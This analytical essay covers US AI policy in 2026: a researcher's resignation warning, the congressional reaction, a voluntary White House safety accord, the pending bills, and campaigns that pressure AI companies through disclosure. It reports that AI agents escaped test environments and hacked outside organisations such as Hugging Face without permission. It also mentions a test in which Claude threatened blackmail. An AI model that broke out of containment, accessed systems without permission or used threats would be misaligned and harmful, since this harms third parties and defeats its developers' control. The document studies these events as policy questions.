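The incidents and warnings that moved Burnham came mostly from American companies, which the American government is best placed to regulate. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI could kill everyone. AI quickly became a more prominent issue, and legislators whom campaigners had struggled to reach began asking them for meetings. Three weeks later President Trump and six companies signed an unenforceable safety accord, but by early December Congress had still not passed a law.

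| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | Trump signs an order suggesting that companies give the government 30 days to review new models before release |
| Summer | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclose that their models got out of test environments |
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 28 July | A public statement by employees of frontier AI companies has 1,134 signatures |
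| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, calls for slower development |
| 14 September | Trump calls the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the accord; Senator Ted Cruz blocks a safety bill |
| Around the start of October | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rogue AI |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
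| 4 December | Three major proposals are before Congress and none is law |

### Incidents with real victims

The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the best known of several incidents that AI companies disclosed that summer. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta also reported a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that some of the targeted organisations never noticed. The public therefore depended heavily on the companies to find and disclose these incidents.

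Earlier evidence of AI acting against its developers' wishes came mostly from artificial tests, such as the one in which Claude threatened blackmail. The summer's incidents had real victims, so officials could respond to them without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

Some legislators had introduced bills before Coxon resigned. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and a bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Eleven related bills on subjects such as research funding and teacher training had cleared a House committee in July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In Kingdon's terms, the policy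 stream was well ahead of the political stream.

### What Coxon claimed

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In his thread, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said executives and senior researchers spoke more mildly to the press but told him in private that they were afraid. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because they trusted nobody else to. He proposed agreements between American companies to slow down and possibly a temporary ban on making models more capable.

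The thread contained no test results or leaked documents. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon later said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he worried about what pressure to win would make companies do. He had been at Anthropic for only four months. He offered testimony about other people's beliefs, which those people could confirm or deny.

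Two senior colleagues confirmed Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI do what its developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but that the risk from present models was low. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the exchange the next morning. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that concern tended to grow with seniority.

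Hubinger's estimate covers a longer period than Coxon's warning. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would imply about a 4% chance by the end of 2030 (1 − 0.9^0.43). But 10% was Hubinger's minimum, and someone who expects AI to start improving itself soon would probably place more of the risk in the early years.

Anthropic did not dispute the thread. A spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and that the industry should coordinate the pace of its releases, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. OpenAI did not comment.

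The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) made one of the more careful objections in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. He accepted that Coxon was sincere but considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He thought AI would keep running into research problems that need intuition and creativity, so it would speed up its own development much less than the companies' staff expected. He also thought that people inside these companies, above all Anthropic, work in an atmosphere of almost religious intensity that distorts their forecasts. If he is right, Hubinger and Marks are good evidence of what Anthropic's researchers believe but much weaker evidence that the belief is true, because colleagues who talk to each other every day do not form their opinions independently.

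### Why this warning spread

International Business Times, citing Deadline, reported nearly 76 million views of the thread within hours, and Mint later reported more than 125 million. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read it will have been much smaller. A better measure is the pollster David Shor's finding that AI's salience among voters rose as much in one week of September as in the whole previous year. Even then, it ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, according to figures in the AI newsletter thezvi. It had ranked 29th in the survey that Rogelberg cited after the Bores race.

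Lambert compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which he thought the Hugging Face hack and AI's recent successes in mathematics had since dried out. The timing of two other resignations fits his view. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February saying the "world is in peril", and Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June over a military contract, but neither resignation set off a comparable national argument.

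Shor's figures suggest that the incidents alone were not enough. That one week matched the previous year, which included the Hugging Face hack and the July statement by employees of frontier AI companies, 867 of whom signed by name (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). If insiders' support had been sufficient, that statement should have raised salience sharply at the time.

Lambert's other main explanation is that frightening claims attract attention, but people have been publishing such claims about AI since 2023, so fear alone cannot explain why this one spread. Publicity helped more, as Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive, and on the same day Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast. Lambert suspects that Coxon also told campaign groups in advance, but thinks nobody involved expected the result. Publicity can explain why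 the story spread quickly at first, but many exclusive stories about AI are forgotten within a day.

Coxon was also an unusually good messenger. He had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would vest, so he had little to gain from inflating the company's value. That made his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, as critics often do with talk of extinction. Colleagues still at the company then publicly supported him. Readers can judge whether the people building self-improving AI seem frightened even if they can't judge the technical arguments, and one person quitting a well-paid job makes a clearer story than a list of 867 names.

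The most plausible explanation is that the incidents made the warning believable, while the messenger and the press made people notice it. It is hard to be more precise about a single event. Shor's week may also have included Amodei's essay of 12 September, which Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported, so the essay and their support could account for some of the rise.

The thread's success fits poorly with the message tests, in which extinction ranked last. Those tests measured how an average reader responded to a short text with no named author. Coxon's thread had a named author, blamed two named companies and made a specific request, all of which the better advice on framing recommends. It may also have reached the small minority who respond strongly to warnings of extinction and then repeat them to others.

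A member of the FrameWorks Institute argued in The Contrarian in December that talk of an unavoidable apocalypse makes people give up on regulation. The events of September offer little support for this as a general rule, since demands for regulation grew along with the fear. But Coxon had told readers that companies could still choose differently, so the response to his thread is weak evidence of how people react to fatalistic warnings.

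### Members of Congress start asking

Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used to struggle to get legislators' attention. After the resignation, about six representatives came to a meeting he had planned with one, and they asked how much time was left and what they should do. He told New York magazine's Intelligencer that it seemed to be the first time they had asked such questions. The awareness theory would predict this, because these members had evidently not thought much about the danger before.

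Most of the legislators who reacted in public already had a position. Lieu called the thread "exhibit number 739" for passing his kill switch bill. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had become convinced of the danger by reading Soares's book, according to thezvi. On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, he and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Casar's case shows that publishing can persuade an official, but many of his colleagues took a similar interest only after a year of other events.

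The resignation sped up activity among people who could influence the legislative schedule. On 11 September, a group of Democrats led by Sam Liccardo of California asked Speaker Mike Johnson in a letter to keep the House in session until it passed AI safeguards. Johnson replied on television that rushing would lose the race to China, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, a repost of a CNBC report. The night Amodei's essay appeared, Senate Republican leader John Thune called Democrat Amy Klobuchar about a bill they were writing together. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a kill switch measure of his own.

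Yet a week after the resignation, Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch, several of them told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). The House was about to recess until after the election. Asked about AI, Senator Rick Scott of Florida pointed out that Congress had not even passed a budget. Democrat Don Beyer thought several AI bills had enough support to pass and called the delay "very much a leadership issue" (Associated Press, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing*, 2026).

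Around the start of October, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by rogue AI agents. Its witnesses included Kokotajlo and the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Thezvi reprints notes by an observer, who wrote that the senators already knew the details of the Hugging Face hack and that all of them wanted new legislation and stricter liability for developers. One asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI to build better AI. The observer was delighted and may have judged the senators generously, and senators who attend a hearing on rogue AI probably care more about it than those who don't. Still, few senators could have discussed the subject in such detail in 2023.

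Ted Cruz best illustrates why such knowledge did not produce a law. He said on television that he had read Coxon's whole thread and found it "highly concerning". On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which one senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and given it access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that federal standards also had to address the "patchwork" of state laws.

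Cruz had wanted preemption since 2025, so he had a reason to hold back a safety bill until he got something in exchange. He may also have thought Warner's bill was badly designed, since it was new and did not yet have a number. Either way, he blocked it after reading the warning and taking it seriously.

### Trump's reasons for resisting

Trump had addressed the subject before September. His June order suggested a voluntary 30-day government review of new models, though the proposal met resistance inside his administration, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. But when the companies' leaders asked for more oversight, he called the danger a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and said the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

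His question about the companies' motives was reasonable, but his answer was not the only possible one. Companies can sincerely want some regulation and still lobby for a version that suits them. Philip Morris had supported a tobacco law that its rivals expected to lock in its lead. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop.

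Trump's allies most often cited competition with China. Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead, and that companies wanting to slow down could do so without being told. His second claim is weak because a company that slows down alone can lose customers and investors to its rivals, which is the pressure Coxon described. The first is stronger, though a mutual halt like Forsberg's would largely address it. But by 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He may have expected China to cheat, or disliked limits regardless of what China did.

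Voters do not seem to have forced this position on Trump. Shor found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI, even when the poll mentioned the risk from China. Money could have mattered more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. But the Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's AI order, so the donation cannot explain where Trump's view came from, though it might have made him less willing to change it. AP also reports that he believes AI helps drive the stock market.

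Trump's administration acted more cautiously than he spoke. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who wants mandatory tests, said in September that officials were already doing some testing informally. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill requiring government approval before release as a formal version of what the administration was doing. Officials apparently took the danger seriously enough to examine models, though Trump objected to a law requiring them to.

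### The accord, clause by clause

Johnson said on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. The executives came for lunch on 29 September and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the leaders had drafted the list of principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

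| Clause | What the accord asks of each company | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Internal controls to monitor models in training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended hacking | Definitions of "robust" controls and "alignment", and a way to measure them |
| Second layer | An internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Protection for staff who report problems outside the company |
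| Third layer | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Names of auditors, standards for audits and a duty to publish results |
| Fourth layer | An independent committee of the board to receive the reports | A duty to tell the government |
| Meetings | Regular meetings with the other companies to set standards | A deadline, or a role for the public |
| Future law | Acceptance that "it may make sense" to turn these steps into law | Support for any particular bill |

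The accord has no penalties, no federal agency supervises it, and its wording is weak. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies notes that the signers only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a promise. This criticism is slightly too harsh, since the companies are also "committed to doing this", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but a commitment to have an auditor means little until someone decides what the auditor may see.

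Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, noticed a larger omission, that the accord does not mention the pace of development, even though several of these executives had called for slowing it two weeks earlier (Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*). Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

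The outside audit is the most useful clause. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* compares it to the audits that banks and public companies undergo, which exist because managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. The clause also goes further than California's SB 53, which requires no audits. In early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline makes the promise easier to check but does not by itself create a penalty for developers who miss it.

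Reports differ on who signed for OpenAI. AP named Sam Altman in December, but Infosecurity Magazine, Nautilus, Hindustan Times (*Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*) and The Daily Beast (*Trump, 80, Launches 'Super Intelligence' Crusade With Embarrassing Mistake*) all named Brockman. The Reuters report *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also lists Brockman among the executives at the meeting, and Altman gave the main speech at an OpenAI event that day. AP was almost certainly mistaken. Brockman was also a main donor to Leading the Future, which had attacked Bores over a bill with stricter duties than the accord's.

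The other signers were Zuckerberg, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign.

The accord's title is misleading. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so the accord covers today's frontier models under a name that campaigners use for something much more powerful. Trump also asked Congress to put the new term into law. If Congress did, a bill to ban superintelligence would sound as if it banned existing AI, such as chatbots.

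Coxon's resignation probably affected the accord's timing more than its content. The clause on hacking was a response to the summer's incidents. The invitation followed the executives' public calls for restraint, which came within days of the resignation. But more than 1,100 employees had signed their own statement on pacing in July, so Amodei might have written his essay anyway. Without the uproar in September, Trump would have had little reason to appear with six companies on the White House driveway to talk about safety. He also needed to respond to the calls for legislation, and a voluntary accord let him do so without supporting a bill.

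### Investigations that needed no new law

The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents and the companies' loss of control of their models. Thezvi, which follows the AI safety debate closely, reported finding no one who objected. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and Hawley had begun a Senate inquiry into the company the week of the resignation. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack.

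These inquiries could begin quickly because each depended on one official or organisation using existing powers. The FTC, for example, did not need the votes of 60 senators. Its inquiry also gave some support to Trump's claim that the government already had power over AI companies. But existing powers are a poor substitute for safety rules. The commission can punish a company for unfair or deceptive practices, and it might argue that a company misled customers about its security, but no federal statute specifies how well a developer must contain an AI agent during a test. The commission also said it did not want to get in the way of American dominance in AI.

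Investigators can, however, demand documents that companies would never publish, like the ones that hurt the tobacco companies in court. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If investigators obtained those warnings, later lawsuits and hearings could use them. As of early December, none of the inquiries appears to have produced a penalty.

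### Three federal proposals

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
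| Form in early December | Revised bill | Introduced bill | Discussion draft |
| Main approach | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Government evaluators working inside AI companies |
| Other powers | Government can block dangerous models | Government can block dangerous models | Developers liable for unintended harm to third parties; government can limit how fast capabilities grow |
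| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Schiff's bill would go furthest in requiring companies to get permission, since it amounts to a licence for each advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Coxon asked for, because it is the only bill that would let the government control the pace of development. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin around December 2028. By then, Coxon's more pessimistic forecasts would have come true or proved wrong.

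The proposals all leave stronger state laws alone, so they should unite Democrats more easily than the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which included three years of preemption. But they offer little to Cruz, who had said that federal standards must deal with state laws.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor, so Johnson and Cruz will lose the positions they used to resist legislation. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would be the natural choice to replace Cruz as chair. She opposes both light regulation and preemption by a weak federal standard. A safety bill will therefore have a much better chance of a hearing and a vote.

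Even after the election, Democrats will need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate or override a veto, and they will also have to agree among themselves. In early December, AP found no consensus among them on the main ideas for a bill, on preemption, or on whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, but doubted they could do so and still satisfy their own voters.

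Even if a bill passed, Trump could decide how well it was enforced. All three proposals place the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose head the president appoints and can dismiss. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax could leave posts empty or have every model approved. Giving "independent judges" a role, as Cruz wants, would reduce this problem somewhat.

Others are more hopeful. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits, told AP that public interest and the growing number of state laws had created "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. A deal would probably have to include something Trump wants, such as preemption of some state laws, and Democrats have more power over its terms than they had in September. Another serious incident could also change the bargaining. Warner said Congress never acts until it has a "holy heck moment", and for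 most members the summer's hacks had not been enough.

By early December the federal response had reached the third step on the scale of outcomes, a voluntary commitment. Officials had paid close attention, many had taken public positions, and six companies had signed the accord. The administration was also reviewing models before release, but no statute required it to continue. Congress had not passed a binding rule on frontier AI, and investigators were trying to enforce older laws that barely covered it. The auditors' deadline at the end of the month will be an early test of whether the companies keep their commitment.

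## When published evidence is aimed at the companies themselves

Some campaigners publish evidence to put pressure on companies directly, because a company can change its own conduct without waiting for Congress or Parliament. Fewer people can block the change, and a chief executive can sometimes approve it in a day. But voters can't remove a chief executive who refuses, so the campaign needs others who can penalize the company for refusing, such as employees, customers, investors or a regulator.

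### Factories that had to publish their pollution

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Eight months later, a leak from the company's plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that created the Toxics Release Inventory. If a manufacturer had at least ten employees and used more than a set amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals, it had to report each year how much of that chemical it released into air, water and land or sent elsewhere for disposal. The law did not limit the releases, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could fine a plant that failed to report.

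Some companies reacted before the public saw any figures. In 1988 Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992. The EPA published the first national data in June 1989. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999.

Investors reacted too. James Hamilton, an American political economist, estimated how far each company's shares moved on the day of publication beyond what the wider market would explain:

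abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a and b describe how the company's shares had usually moved with the market. Hamilton found that the average company in the inventory lost about $4.1 million in value that day, a small amount for a large manufacturer. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen then looked at the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most. These companies later cut their emissions more than other companies in their industries, which suggests that managers noticed the losses.

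Researchers still disagree about how much of the national decline came from disclosure. Plants across the country started reporting at the same time, which left no good comparison group, and nobody had comparable figures for earlier years. Other policies could also have contributed to the decline. In 1990 Congress ordered limits on 189 air pollutants, many of them in the inventory, and an international treaty was forcing manufacturers to stop using solvents that damage the ozone layer. The EPA was also asking companies to make large voluntary cuts in 17 of the inventory's chemicals.

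The figures were also flawed, because plants could estimate their releases instead of measuring them. When Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors, the large reductions companies claimed for lead and nitric acid did not match the readings. Lori Bennear pointed out that a plant stops reporting once its use of a chemical drops below the reporting threshold, so its releases seem to vanish even if it still pollutes. She estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the same were true nationally, the real fall behind a reported 45% could be as little as 27%. Madhu Khanna and colleagues found that chemical companies whose share prices had fallen released less on site but sent more waste elsewhere, so the total hardly changed.

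The inventory probably made some companies pollute less, though it may well have caused less than half of the reported improvement. It has lasted because the law requires it. The EPA weakened some of the reporting requirements in 2006, and Congress restored them in 2009. AI campaigners have mostly worked without such a law, so they have had to rely on leaks, companies' promises and whatever companies choose to publish.

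### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. They could not reveal that the promise existed. Employees who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left that spring, expecting to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

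Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, that he had not known about the threat, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents that carried his signature and allowed OpenAI to take back earned equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them, and that it would remove the term from future agreements.

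The change required little of OpenAI. It gave up a threat it said it had never carried out, and did not have to delay a product or spend more on safety. Refusing could have hurt the company, because current employees had just learned that it might take their savings if they left and spoke freely. Employees had shown their power six months earlier, when more than 700 of about 770 threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Altman as chief executive, which it did. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also punish companies whose contracts discourage people from reporting wrongdoing to it, and that July whistleblowers asked it to investigate OpenAI's agreements.

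The article clearly gave employees new information, which they could act on immediately. Altman's claim not to have known makes this case seem to support the awareness theory too, but his signature makes that claim hard to rely on.

The release from the old promises should last, because OpenAI gave it in writing and former employees could use it in court. It also made later warnings easier. When Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly in September 2026, the old terms could have put any OpenAI equity he held at risk. However, OpenAI did not release anyone from their duty to keep business secrets, so former employees may call the company reckless but could still get into trouble for publishing the documents that prove it.

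### Google and the late safety report

Google was one of 16 companies that made safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. It promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models before release and to be open about how it did so. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April, by which time anyone could use the model for free.

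According to PauseAI UK (2026), which coordinated the protest, more than 60 British politicians signed a letter to the head of Google DeepMind about the commitments. TIME then confirmed that the company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to the model before releasing it. Google replied that it was keeping its promises. It had earlier described the March version as experimental.

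Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is meant. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing test results, and companies agreed to explain how governments were involved in testing "if at all", so a company could leave governments out and still comply. The complaint about lateness is stronger, because a safety report is much less useful after millions of people may already have used the model. Calling the model experimental does not answer that complaint, since the risks do not depend on the label.

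Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. It published safety documents when it released the model in November 2025, and said the British institute had received early access. This probably took some staff time and perhaps a few days. The politicians could not fine Google, and there is no sign that customers left, so embarrassment was the main penalty. Journalists had been criticising the missing report since April, and competitors usually published theirs at launch, so the letter may have added only a little pressure.

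Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so Google's later reports are weak evidence of whether the letter had a lasting effect. Giving the British institute access to models is still voluntary, and Anthropic reportedly withheld one from it in 2026. In evidence to Parliament in January 2026, PauseAI UK cited the Gemini episode as proof that voluntary sharing was not enough. It proposed requiring Britain's cyber response team to pass information about AI incidents to the institute within 72 hours.

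### Scorecards

A regular scorecard lets readers compare companies and follow them over time, whereas a letter about one late report is soon forgotten. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies on subjects such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
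|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

All five did better after a year, but the institute also changed its questions and some of its graders, so part of the improvement may not be real. One real improvement was that OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy by July 2025, the only company in the index to have done so, although the institute noted that it did this only after reporters had exposed its exit agreements. On plans for preventing an existential catastrophe, no company scored above a D in either 2025 edition. The grades rose where improvement was easiest, since publishing a policy takes little effort and nobody yet knows how to produce a convincing plan for controlling superintelligence.

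The average score on another scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, rose and then fell. Stanford researchers started the index in October 2023 to score companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including the data and computing behind them. The average rose from 37 to 58 by May 2024, after the researchers invited companies to submit information and several disclosed things they had never published. By December 2025 it had dropped to about 41. The researchers had made some questions harder, but companies had also become more secretive. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, partly because it had not published a technical report on its latest flagship model.

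Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the Biden White House from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. The researchers could count only what companies had made public, so a company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero. Companies have some reason not to describe their defences in detail, but their commitments are of little use if outsiders cannot check them.

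The pollution inventory had two advantages over all three scorecards. Factories had to report, and they reported physical quantities that air monitoring could sometimes show to be wrong. An AI company can refuse to answer, and most of what it does publish describes its intentions and procedures. It is also hard to find a customer or investor who has abandoned a company over a bad grade. Meta got an F in 2024 and continued to attract both. The scorecards are useful to reporters, recruits and legislators who want to know which company is lagging, but they have not by themselves made any company accept an expensive restriction.

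### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic has come first in every edition of the safety index, but it has faced the angriest campaign over broken promises. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that Anthropic promised in its original 2023 policy not to train or release models beyond certain levels of risk without the required protections. Keeping that promise might have meant stopping while competitors carried on. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one careful company would do little good if less careful ones kept going.

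The promise already had an exception. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic had allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them, and calls this a relaxation of its commitments. Mengesha argues that such promises generally erode because a company that slows down bears the burden itself while everybody shares the benefit, and because written triggers take away managers' freedom to change their minds when a competitor gets ahead. Olson made much the same argument about the members of large groups. So even a chief executive who fully believes the warnings may not act on them unless other companies do too.

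Nobody was in a good position to punish Anthropic for dropping the promise. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its safety plan as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic had in any case written a separate document to comply with SB 53. And one of its most powerful customers wanted fewer restrictions. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still fighting the White House in court over a demand that it remove some limits on the Defence Department's use of its models.

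Critics then turned to investors. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the signatories as a rare coalition, which included Nate Soares, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of building AI faster. At least 80 people signed at first, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 by 24 November.

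Part of the charge came from Anthropic's own documents. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, which could give it an edge over competitors. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who signed the statement, urged people to think twice before investing. His institute had ranked Anthropic first three times but had never graded it above a C+, so he could consistently believe that Anthropic was the safest large developer and still not safe.

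Investors were not discouraged. The offering raised about $81 billion, the most in history, and the shares went up over the following days. Most of what the signatories told investors was already in Anthropic's own filing, which contained about 94 pages of risks. Even unhappy shareholders could not have changed the company's policy. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a special class of share lets the founders largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay. Shareholders can sell, which might eventually make it harder for the company to raise money, but it had plenty at the end of 2026.

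Campaigns like this one may also teach other companies to promise less, if critics punish a company that breaks a promise more severely than competitors that never made one. Anthropic attracted the statement largely because it had made promises and published its fears. The signatories fairly answered that Anthropic had benefited from its promises by using them to recruit staff and win trust.

### The training delay

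On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces his reasons. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time, and it especially wanted to improve the protection of its model weights. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

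The statement of 18 November cannot have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported at the time that the delay was for more than a month and was meant to strengthen safeguards against the theft of model weights and intellectual property. Those weights are Anthropic's most valuable property, so it had a commercial reason to protect them, whatever it thought about catastrophe.

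The July statement by employees of AI companies may have contributed. But according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Amodei and several other founders also signed it, so it is poor evidence that staff forced a reluctant management to act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said in September that he had changed his mind over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. If that is right, evidence did change a powerful person's view, but he saw much of it from inside the company and did not need campaigners to publish it.

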